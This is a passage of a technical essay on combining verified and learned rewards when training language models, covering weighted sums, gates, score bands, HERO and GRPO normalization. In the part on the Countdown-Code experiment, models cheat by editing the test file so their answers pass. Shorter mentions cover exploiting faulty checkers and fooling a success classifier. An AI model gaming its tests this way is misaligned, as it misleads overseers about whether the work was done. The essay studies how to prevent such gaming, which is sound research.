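Each weight now has one best policy, which changes gradually with the weight but earns slightly less reward. With equal weights, its average rewards are (0.48, 0.48), just below the (0.5, 0.5) of an even mix of A and B without C. The best policy gives C some probability because dropping it would move the policy further from its starting point. After subtracting the penalty, the best policy scores 0.476, while the even mix scores only 0.459.

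β determines how gradual the change is. With β = 0.01, the policy writes B 88% of the time at a weight of 0.49 and A 88% of the time at a weight of 0.51, so the change is again almost a jump. With β = 1, the policy writes A only 52% of the time even when the tests have all the weight.

Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability. The bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform starting policy. They prove that with the bonus, the best value changes continuously with the weights, and every Pareto-optimal value of the modified problem can be reached with some choice of weights. They varied the bonus's strength from 0.02 to 0.8 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Stronger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance fell.

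The result also depends on the starting policy, which is far from uniform in a language model. If the model initially writes C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, training with equal weights and β = 0.1 still leaves C at 77%. A developer may therefore get mostly C from a weighted sum that never gives it the highest score, because the model mostly wrote C before training. The formula also gives zero probability to any response that the starting policy never writes.

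### Spacing the weights

Even with the penalty, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results. In the table above, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.11 to the average share of tests passed, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.34.

Jiang and colleagues work out how fast the result moves along the front as the weight changes. Their measure subtracts the KL penalty from both rewards. For a single prompt, their formula amounts to

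speed(w) = (1/β) √( w² + (1 − w)² ) Var( r₁ − r₂ )

where r₁ is the reward with weight w, r₂ is the other reward, and the variance is over the responses that the policy draws at that weight. The variance is large when the policy often draws both responses that favour the first reward and responses that favour the second. In the coding example, the speed is about 6.0 at w = 0.5 and 0.8 at w = 0.3, a sevenfold difference. A smaller β makes the result move faster where the policy is evenly split, which is the jump again in a milder form.

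Their method, SURF, corrects for this by choosing weights whose results are evenly spaced along the front. It begins with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy for each and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It uses these distances to estimate where on the front each weight's result lies, then picks new weights whose results should be equally far apart. The policies continue training from where they were, and the cycle repeats. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with N gaps between the weights, the error in the estimated positions falls to a level proportional to 1/N², under conditions that include a smooth front and sufficiently accurate training.

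Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test problem in which an agent trades the value of treasure against travel time. With evenly spaced weights, the longest gap between neighbouring results on this problem was 17 times the shortest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45.

The team also tried SURF on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts. One reward model scored each summary's quality and another its faithfulness to the post, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. With the same training budget for each policy, the ratio of longest to shortest gap fell from 5.9 to 2.9. That ratio varied widely between batches of 64 prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.4 for SURF. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Both rewards were learned, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles a pass/fail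 check, whose scores take only two values.

### Where the dents return

The convexity argument assumes that the model can represent any mix of two policies and that people sample its responses at random. Neither assumption always holds.

Many applications use deterministic decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This does not always produce the most probable response. When it does, the trained policies in the KL example return B for every weight below 0.5 and A for every weight above it, and never return C. Qiu and colleagues confirm that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic.

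The loss is smaller over a large set of prompts, because a deterministic model can still answer some prompts in the manner of A and others in the manner of B. Similarly, in the example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent that may not randomize can alternate between the first two actions, which beats always taking the third as long as the agent does not discount later rewards too steeply. The loss is not reduced for a user with a single prompt.

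The limit also applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. The options are then a fixed list, and if both A and B are on it, no weights will select C. If a policy writes the three answers equally often, four draws include both A and B 62% of the time, and sixteen draws include both 99.7% of the time. A larger sample thus makes the system less likely to return C, the compromise.

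The same reasoning covers other choices from a list. *CRAFT* (2026) chooses among candidate prompts by task score and length, so its use of the standard argument against weighted sums is sound. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to selecting training examples from a dataset. It represents a preference as a direction in the space of rewards and keeps the Pareto-optimal or nearly Pareto-optimal examples closest to that direction. With equal weights in the coding example, the direction runs along the diagonal from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.5), so the method picks C, which lies on it. The argument holds for selecting examples, but the paper defines the goal of training as high average rewards, and a policy that mixes A and B still has better averages than one that imitates C.

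Limited capacity can make the curve of average rewards bend inward. Suppose a tiny model writes two tokens, each "a" with probability p and "b" otherwise, and the second token cannot depend on the first. The model can adjust only p. One reward gives 1 for "aa" and the other gives 1 for "bb", so the averages are p² and (1 − p)², which trace the curve √z₁ + √z₂ = 1 from the previous section. Maximizing a weighted sum therefore leads only to p = 0 or p = 1 and misses compromises such as p = 0.5, which scores (0.25, 0.25). If the second token could depend on the first, the model could write "aa" half the time and "bb" the other half, averaging (0.5, 0.5). The curve bends inward because the tiny model can write either response every time but cannot mix the two without also writing "ab" and "ba".

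*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* bases its case on the non-convex relation between a network's parameters and its average rewards. That relation does not by itself produce a dent in the set of attainable average rewards. A model with a separate adjustable score for every response also has a non-convex relation, but its attainable set is convex because it can represent every mix of responses. This non-convexity can make it harder for training to find the best policy, which is a different problem from having no suitable weights.

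Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed limited capacity in a simple network that makes several numerical predictions from the same input. The tasks share one hidden layer, and training minimizes a weighted sum of their errors. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once. With fewer units, lowering the error on one task can raise it on another. The attainable errors then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie where the surfaces meet, in a valley that no choice of weights can reach.

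Hu and colleagues show that, for a hidden layer with one unit, weights can reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no two are negatively correlated. Under some technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. For randomly chosen tasks, it quickly becomes unlikely to hold as the number of tasks grows. With two tasks it always holds, because reversing one sign turns a negative correlation into a positive one. In this model, weights can therefore miss part of the front only when there are at least three tasks, and a developer with one learned and one verified reward has only two objectives. The analogy is loose, since a language model responds to thousands of different prompts and its rewards are not prediction errors.

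Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks from SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of a robot's arms. They trained 100,000 one-unit networks with random weights on the tasks. The results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, with good performance on one or two tasks. Two algorithms designed for several objectives found balanced solutions in the middle. Hu and colleagues also prove that choosing between two trained networks at random makes the front convex again. For language models, this would mean keeping two models and picking one at random for each prompt. The analysis covers only linear networks whose hidden layers have either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks, and they leave open whether it extends to nonlinear networks.

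Results from larger networks are more favorable to weighted sums. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain sum of the task losses, with all weights equal to 1, with several specialized algorithms. The comparison included a two-task image problem, a 40-task problem on photographs of faces and a reinforcement learning benchmark. No specialized algorithm consistently beat the plain sum once the team added standard techniques against overfitting. Most of these algorithms also require more computation, because they calculate a separate gradient for each task.

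The two findings are compatible. Kurin and colleagues measured mainly how well the networks did on average across tasks, and a plain sum can do well on that measure even if it cannot reach some compromises. Hu and colleagues found that weights cannot reach every compromise in a very small network. A large language model has far more capacity than a one-unit network, but it also has far more to fit, so neither result settles whether its trade-off surface has dents or how deep they are.

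## Wrong answers that score well, and rewards built to prevent them

Random mixing can fill a dent in the Pareto front, but it cannot fix a second weakness of weighted sums. When a weighted sum scores a single response, a high learned reward can make up for a failed check, so the response with the highest total may be wrong.

### When a wrong answer wins

A response that fails a pass/fail check has a higher weighted sum than one that passes whenever

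w_p ( r_p(wrong) − r_p(right) ) > w_v

With weights of 1 on the check and 0.3 on the learned reward, a wrong answer with a learned score of 5 gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. A correct answer with a learned score of 1 gets 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so training favours the wrong one. Even with the lower weight on the learned reward, a lead of more than 3.33 points in learned score outweighs a pass, and raw reward model scores have no upper limit.

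A weight that is large enough at the start of training may also become too small later. When Tao and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-check mathematics problems with a reward model alone, its average learned score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. *FLOORA* (2026), a paper on a language model for architectural design, describes a combined reward in which the verified rewards run from 0 to 1. The reward model's raw output reached an average of 28.7 by the end of training, while geometric correctness, one of the verified rewards, ended at only 0.38, with a wide margin of error (±0.19 over three runs). The verified rewards were consistently high once the team rescaled the learned score.

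### What averages leave out

Even if no wrong answer outscores a right one, the average of a weighted sum does not record which successes occur together. Compare two policies, with "liked" meaning a learned reward of 1 and "not liked" a learned reward of 0:

| | Correct and liked | Correct only | Liked only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Policy Q | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

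Policies P and Q are each correct half the time and liked half the time, so both have the expected reward vector (0.5, 0.5), and every weighted sum gives them the same score. Yet half of P's responses are both correct and liked, while none of Q's are. If Q became correct 51% of the time and was still liked half the time, it would score higher than P for any positive weight on the check.

The missing information is the average of the product of the two rewards:

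E[ r_v r_p ] = E[ r_v ] E[ r_p ] + Cov( r_v, r_p )

The first term is 0.25 for both policies. The covariance, which measures how much the two rewards rise and fall together, is +0.25 for P and −0.25 for Q. The average product, which is how often each policy earns both rewards, is therefore 0.5 for P and 0 for Q.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the general distinction. Let u be a utility function, which turns a list of rewards into one number. A developer can apply u to the average rewards or average the utilities of the individual outcomes:

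utility of averages: u( E[ r ] )  average of utilities: E[ u( r ) ]

If u is a weighted sum, the utility of the average rewards equals the average utility. Otherwise, maximizing one can lead to a very different policy than maximizing the other. Suppose u is the lower of the two rewards. The utility of the average rewards is then 0.5 for both P and Q, but the average utility is 0.5 for P and 0 for Q.

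Which one is appropriate depends on who is affected by the outcomes. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and only the averages matter. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed by itself. Someone who asks a language model one question is usually in the second position, because another user's good answer doesn't make up for a bad one.

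Averages of utilities are awkward to optimize in much of reinforcement learning. When u is not linear, an agent that collects rewards over many steps cannot treat past and future rewards separately, and many standard algorithms rely on that separation. The problem does not arise when a language model gets one score for a whole response, because the developer can compute u from the two rewards and train on the result with an ordinary algorithm.

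If the verified reward r_v and the learned reward r_p are each either 0 or 1, any function u of the two can be written as a + b r_v + c r_p + d r_v r_p, because the rewards have four possible combinations and the formula has four constants to fit them. A weighted sum has no product term, so it can represent u only when d = 0.

### Gates and products

The simplest reward that includes this term consists of nothing else:

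R(x, y) = r_v(x, y) r_p(x, y)

With a pass/fail check, this product acts as a gate that gives a response its learned reward if it passes and 0 if it fails. CGPO, a method for training language models under constraints, also uses a gated reward. The second factor doesn't have to be learned. *Residual Advantage* (2026), a paper on training with a teacher model, multiplies correctness by a length factor that is 1 up to 8,000 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 12,000. A correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets 0.5, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

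A gate needs learned scores that are never negative. If a correct answer has a raw score of −2, its product is −2, and the model would do better to fail the check and get 0. The zero point of the learned reward, which made no difference in a weighted sum, therefore matters here. Adding a constant c to every learned score gives

r_v ( r_p + c ) = r_v r_p + c r_v

so the constant acts as a weight on passing the check. A developer who uses a gate to avoid choosing weights still chooses one by deciding where the learned score starts.

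Adding a fixed bonus c for each passing response affects how much accuracy the model will give up. Without the bonus, the expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average learned score of the responses that pass. A policy that passes 90% of the time with an average score of 0.3 gets 0.27, and a policy that passes 40% of the time with an average score of 0.9 gets 0.36. The gate prevents any single wrong answer from beating a right one, but the reward still favours the less accurate policy. With c = 1, the totals are 1.17 and 0.76, so the reward favours the more accurate policy.

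A developer can also use the learned score as a condition instead of a multiplier. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on building a company's own language model, penalizes responses that pass the check but get a reward model score below a threshold. Each prompt has its own threshold because scores for different prompts are not comparable. The threshold that worked best was the average score of eight responses to the same prompt from a much larger model. Thresholds based on reference answers or on the model's own earlier responses worked less well.

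### Right in the right way

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, built a training method called VARL around a product. Their learned reward does not come from preference comparisons. They train a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish human demonstrations from the policy's responses. Its output D is the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration:

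R(x, y) = r_v(x, y) D(x, y)

The discriminator keeps training as the policy changes, but only on responses that pass the check, because its scores for the others don't affect the reward. The team considered other functions of D, including the log-odds, log( D / (1 − D) ), which is negative whenever D is below 0.5. This brings back the problem of negative scores, where a higher pass rate can lower the average reward. D itself is always between 0 and 1, so it avoids this problem.

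In the first experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters repaired Python programs, and unit tests checked the repairs. VARL raised its accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone. But the model trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while the model trained with VARL made edits about as small as those of human programmers.

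In a second experiment, on short stories, training with the discriminator raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training without it produced a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories, more than half of which had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. The check was another language model's judgment of which story was better, so the result is not evidence about verified rewards in the strict sense.

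The third experiment is the most relevant to the choice between a sum and a product. In Countdown-Code, a model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return both its solution and the file that tests it. It can cheat by changing the test file. Damani and colleagues measured cheating as the gap between the pass rates on the returned and original tests. The gap was above 96% for models that imitated the demonstrations and were then trained on the check, even with a KL penalty, and 1% for VARL. VARL also raised real accuracy from 20% to 60%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating.

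Replacing the product with a plain sum, r_v + D, made little difference in program repair but a large one in Countdown-Code. To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and get D = 0.5, because the discriminator cannot distinguish them from demonstrations. Cheating always passes the altered test, but the discriminator recognizes it and gives it D = 0. The sum then averages 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for honest attempts and 1 for cheating, while the product averages 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for honest attempts and 0 for cheating.

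Here the learned score compensates for a weak check, which is the reverse of the usual reason for a gate. A product can serve either purpose because a zero on either score makes the whole reward zero. However, the team tested the sum only with equal weights. In the invented example, doubling the weight on D would give honesty a reward of 1.2 and cheating a reward of 1, so a tuned sum might have done better. Training a policy and a discriminator against each other is also unstable, and the results depend on what the discriminator sees. When it read full stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely.

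### Score bands

A gate gives the same score to every failing response. Score bands keep the differences between them by giving right and wrong answers separate ranges. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), on a family of mathematics models from Alibaba, uses this formula:

R = σ( 0.5 r_p ) + ( r_v − 1 )

The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model, and its value is strictly between 0 and 1. The total is therefore between 0 and 1 for a correct answer, which has r_v = 1, and between −1 and 0 for a wrong answer, which has r_v = 0. Correct answers always get higher rewards than wrong ones, as the report says. In the opening example, the wrong answer with a learned score of 5 now gets −0.08, and the correct answer with a learned score of 1 gets 0.62.

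This formula is still a weighted sum. The −1 is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. Dropping it leaves r_v + σ( 0.5 r_p ), with a weight of 1 on each part. The wrong answer now loses because σ keeps the learned part from varying by more than the reward for passing the check.

This protection ensures that any correct response scores higher than any incorrect one, but a less accurate policy can still have a higher average reward. A policy that is always correct but always has a raw learned score of −4 averages 0.12, while a policy that is correct half the time and always has a raw score of 4 averages 0.38. The conflict between the two rewards is probably milder in Qwen's case, because its reward model learned from correctness. It was trained on 618,000 problems with six responses each, labelled positive if the final answer was right and negative if it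 was wrong. A reward model trained on people's preferences for tone or style would conflict with the correctness check more often.

HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, uses narrower bands. It divides the responses to a prompt into those that pass and those that fail, then rescales the learned scores within each group:

s = ( r_p − min r_p ) / ( max r_p − min r_p + ε )

wrong answers: R = −α + 2α s

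right answers: R = 1 − β + 2β s

The minimum and maximum come from the response's own group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Wrong answers score between −α and α, and right answers between 1 − β and 1 + β. The formula allows α and β to be as large as 1, but the two ranges are separate only if α + β is below 1. The team used 0.05 for both on problems that are easy to check and 0.1 on harder or mixed sets, so the ranges were far apart.

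The following table compares four rewards on four invented answers to one problem. HERO's α and β are 0.05, and the gate applies σ to the learned score to keep it positive.

| Answer | Learned score | Sum with weights 1 and 0.3 | Gate, r_v σ(r_p) | Qwen2.5-Math | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very persuasive | 5 | 1.50 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, fairly persuasive | 2 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
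| Right, plain | 1 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| Right, badly written | −2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The weighted sum ranks a wrong answer first and a right answer last. The other three rewards rank both right answers above both wrong ones, but by different margins. Under Qwen's formula, the badly written right answer scores closer to the persuasive wrong answer than to the plain right one. Under HERO, its score is nine times as far from the persuasive wrong answer's as from the plain right answer's.

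If α and β are equal, HERO's reward is r_v + 2α s − α, which is again a weighted sum. Its average is the pass rate plus a learned part that can vary by at most 2α. With α = 0.05, no gain in learned reward can make up for a drop of more than ten percentage points in the pass rate. But rescaling discards the size of the differences between learned scores. Two right answers with learned scores of 1.0 and 1.1 end up as far apart as two with scores of 1 and 30.

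### How HERO compares with plain blending

Tao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers. They compared HERO with training on the check alone, the reward model alone and weighted sums of the two. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, first averaged over four benchmarks with easily checked answers, then on HardVerify-Math, the 250 hard-to-check problems that the team also used to test checkers.

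| Reward | Four easily checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, weight 0.1 on the check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight 0.5 on the check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, weight 0.9 on the check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best sum of the learned reward and the check scored barely higher than the check alone. HERO beat that sum by 3.3 points on the first measure and 11.8 on the second. Part of this lead comes from giving more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely. Without that weighting, the lead shrinks to 2.1 and 8.0 points. With 250 problems and one attempt at each, sampling error alone is about 3 points for each HardVerify-Math score, so HERO's lead there without the weighting is suggestive rather than conclusive.

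The results were less even on a second model, OctoThinker-8B, which started from a much lower level. It averaged 40.1 on the easily checked benchmarks with HERO and 37.6 with the check alone. With HERO, it scored lower on HardVerify-Math (28.4 against 31.6) but higher on the other hard test, a set of textbook problems.

A reward model ten times as large hardly changed HERO's results. With the larger model, HERO scored 62.8 on the easily checked benchmarks and 71.4 on HardVerify-Math. The width of the bands mattered more. A width parameter of 0.05 worked best for easily checked problems, while 0.1 or 0.2 did better on the mixed set, where the check rejects many answers and training relies more on the learned score.

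### Strict priority orders

A score band puts every right answer above every wrong one and uses the learned score to rank answers within each group. This is called a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use a priority order with three levels. They sort the responses to a prompt by correctness, then sort the correct ones by length in coarse steps, with shorter ones first. The reward model decides the order only among correct answers of similar length, and among wrong answers. The reward is

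R = r_v + τ tanh( n / k − 1 )

where k is the response's rank, n is the lowest rank and τ sets the size of the bonus. Among eight responses, the bonus is almost τ for the first, 0.76τ for the fourth and 0 for the last. Because correct answers already have the better ranks, the bonus widens their lead whatever the value of τ. On mathematics and logic benchmarks, the method did better than four recent training algorithms and used fewer tokens.

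Ranking creates a problem when nearly all the responses to a prompt are correct. Algorithms that compare the responses lower the probability of those that score below average, so a correct answer can become less likely just because it ranks last among correct answers. Niu and colleagues limit how negative the update for a correct answer can be.

A reward formula can easily fail to follow the intended order of priorities. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research ideas and scores them on a checklist with five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. The paper calls this lexicographic, but an idea that meets all five primary items gets 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary items gets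 7. Counting each primary item five times and each secondary item once would put primary items first, because all four secondary items together would be worth less than one primary item.

### Priority between policies

These methods rank individual responses. A developer may want something stronger, which is to rank whole policies by how often they pass the check and consider the learned reward only if there is a tie. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences have this form. They start from the classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, meaning options with random outcomes. A policy is a lottery over responses. The theorem has four conditions:

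- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r in preference, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

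If preferences meet all four conditions, each outcome can be given a single number so that the better lottery always has the higher average, and one reward is enough. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, each outcome needs a list of numbers, whose averages are compared in order of priority.

Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition called Safety First. It supposes an outcome o† so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. For all safe lotteries p and q and every ε > 0,

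ε o† + (1 − ε) p is worse than q

This breaks continuity. Suppose p is better than q and both are safe. A mixture of p and o† is worse than q as long as it contains any o† at all, then becomes better than q when the last trace is gone. At no point are the two equally good. The paper proves that two numbers are enough in this case, provided the preferences between safe lotteries meet all four conditions:

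safe outcome: ( 0, u )  unsafe outcome: ( −1, 0 )

On average, the first number equals the negative of the probability of an unsafe outcome. The second number is a gated reward, since it equals the outcome's utility u if the outcome is safe and zero if it is unsafe.

If failing the check counts as the unsafe outcome, a policy that passes 99.9% of the time beats one that passes 99.8% of the time, even if the first writes far worse. Few developers would want this for spelling or formatting, but some might for a check that detects a dangerous action. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such orders suit only objectives that nobody should trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

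A strict order is also impractical, because two trained models almost never have exactly the same pass rate, so the learned reward would almost never have any influence. *SPA* (2025), which puts harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, notes that fully optimizing harmlessness before turning to helpfulness is infeasible. It instead approximates the strict order by training on pairs of responses in which both measures favour the same one.

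### How large a weight is large enough

A weighted sum can reproduce a priority order between responses if the learned reward has a limited range. Let W be the difference between the highest and lowest possible learned scores, and let δ be the smallest possible difference between two unequal check scores. The check always comes first if

w_v δ > w_p W

For a pass/fail check, δ is 1. Qwen's formula is the limiting case, with both weights equal to 1 and a learned part whose range is just under 1. A check that gives partial credit needs much more weight. In the earlier example of an article with ten requirements, δ is 0.1 and the learned scores ran from 0 to 1.8, so the check needs more than 18 times the weight of the learned reward. If the learned score is unbounded, no weight on the check is large enough.

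No fixed weights make the sum rank every pair of policies by pass rate first and learned reward second. Suppose one policy passes the check 90.0% of the time with an average learned reward of 0, and another passes 89.9% of the time with an average of 1. The first has the higher sum only if the check has more than 1,000 times the weight of the learned reward. If the gap in pass rates were a tenth as large, the check would need more than 10,000 times the weight, and the required ratio grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

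The weighted sum and the priority order may still agree on the best policy. Suppose the weights meet the condition above, the model can treat each prompt separately, and there is no KL penalty. Then the policy with the highest sum always writes a response with the best available check score and, among those responses, the one with the highest learned reward. This is also the best policy in the priority order. But training never starts from that policy, and along the way changes that lower the pass rate can raise the sum.

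A weight that meets the condition gives right answers the higher reward, but with a KL penalty it may still be too small to make the trained model write them reliably, especially if the model rarely wrote them before training. Suppose a model has two possible answers, a wrong one with a learned score of 5 and a right one with a score of 1, and initially writes the right one 0.1% of the time. Under Qwen's formula, the right answer's reward is 0.70 higher. With β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds by e^6.98, or about 1,080, so the best policy writes it only 52% of the time. Doubling the weight on the check would raise that above 99.9%.

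### What these rewards cost

A gate discards the reward model's scores for failed answers. It gives no learning signal when every response to a prompt fails, and it always treats a near miss the same as nonsense. HERO's results suggest that the discarded scores are useful. Grading wrong answers, while giving all right answers the same score, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked benchmarks and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard-to-check ones. Grading the right answers contributed less.

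*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the gate, using the check alone whenever some responses pass and others fail. A learned model takes over only if all of them fail, and it scores each step of the reasoning instead of the whole response. Each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a step that leads to good reasoning counts for more. Compared with training on the check alone, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

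This design's weakness is that it relies on the learned scores for the hardest problems, where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, but much less well on a harder set, where many correct solutions got low scores. To reduce the risk, Agrawal and colleagues compare scores only within a prompt, so a habit that raises all of those scores equally gives no advantage.

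Gates and score bands also rely completely on the check. In a weighted sum, a high learned score can make up for the check wrongly rejecting a correct answer. A gate gives that answer no reward, and a score band puts it below every answer that passed. Tao and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems chosen because the checker had failed to verify their answers. Trained with the check alone, the model averaged 47.4 on the easily checked benchmarks, slightly below its 48.2 before reinforcement learning. It averaged 55.1 with the reward model alone and 56.8 with HERO. HERO can recover some of the loss because it puts a wrongly rejected answer with a high learned score at the top of its lower band, which a plain gate doesn't have.

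A check that accepts wrong answers does a different kind of damage, because correct answers and those that exploit the flaw can get the same reward, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates. The check may also be a learned model. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot training, the reward is a learned score multiplied by the output of a small classifier that predicts from camera images whether the robot succeeded. For a block-stacking task, the final version of that classifier learned from just 392 labelled examples. The classifier acts as a gate on the learned score, but both are estimates, and a robot that fools the classifier also collects the learned score.

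## How training changes the weights

The reward formulas so far assign a reward to each response. Most training algorithms rescale these rewards before updating the model, which can change how much the learned and verified parts count. The weights a developer writes down therefore often differ from the weights that training applies.

### Group normalization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares several responses to the same prompt. For each prompt it takes these steps:

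1. The model writes a group of responses, often between 4 and 16.
2. Each response i gets a total reward Rᵢ, which is here the weighted sum w_v r_v + w_p r_p.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, Aᵢ.
4. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change.

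*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checks, writes the third step as

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R) ) / ( std(R) + ε )

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is harmless, because it removes only what all the responses have in common. The division is what changes the weights.

### When every answer is wrong

Suppose all four answers to a mathematics problem fail the check, and their learned scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The verified reward is 0 for all four, so only the learned scores affect the differences from the mean. With a learned weight of 1, those differences are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, and their standard deviation is 0.112. With a learned weight of 0.01, the differences and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives the same advantages.

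The table compares this with a group in which the first answer, which has the lowest learned score, is right. The check has a weight of 1 throughout, and the figures ignore ε.

| Group | Learned weight | Advantage of answer scoring 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| All wrong | 0.01 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| First answer right | 1 | 1.70 | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 |
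| First answer right | 0.01 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The small weight works as intended in the mixed group, where the three wrong answers get almost equal advantages, but it has no effect in the all-wrong group. The constant ε helps only at extremely small weights. If ε is 0.0001, the top advantage is still 1.23 at a learned weight of 0.01, and it drops to 0.13 only at a weight of 0.0001.

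The division also removes the size of the differences between the scores. Learned scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 would give the same four advantages, even if differences that small are noise in the reward model. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language model agents, proves that the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt has a lower bound that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

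Groups in which every attempt is wrong are common. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all of eight attempts 43% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a standard training set, and on 82.9% in a harder set. After one pass through the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

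The same cancellation occurs when every answer is right, but in that case training favors the correct answers with higher learned scores, which is usually what the developer wants.

### How the balance shifts with the pass rate

In a mixed group, GRPO divides both rewards by the same number, so the exchange rate between them stays as the developer set it. What changes is how much each prompt counts. Suppose a share k of the answers pass, and the learned scores have a standard deviation of s and no relation to correctness. The algorithm then multiplies both weights by

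1 / √( w_v² k(1 − k) + w_p² s² )

With w_v = 1, w_p = 0.1, s = 1 and sixteen answers per prompt, the effective weights are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Effective weight on the check | Effective weight on the learned score | Share of the variance that comes from the learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (all scores equal) | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.82 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.23 | 5% |
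| 8 | 1.96 | 0.20 | 4% |

A point of learned score therefore counts five times as much on a prompt the model always fails as on one it solves half the time. As the model improves, prompts move from one row to another, so the balance between the learned and verified rewards changes even though the weights in the sum stay fixed.

The denominator also changes if the learned score is related to correctness. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a total reward is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. In the four-answer example with equal weights, the standard deviation is 0.35 if the right answer has the lowest learned score and 0.52 if it has the highest. A point of reward therefore changes the advantage about 1.5 times as much in the first case. Their method replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which do not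 depend on scale. By their formula, the all-wrong group with a learned weight of 0.01 gets advantages between −0.0015 and 0.0015, so the small weight again limits the effect of the learned score.

### A small reward that took over

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, encountered the all-wrong problem with language model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. It also received a reward for correctly predicting its next observation, up to a total of 0.1 per episode.

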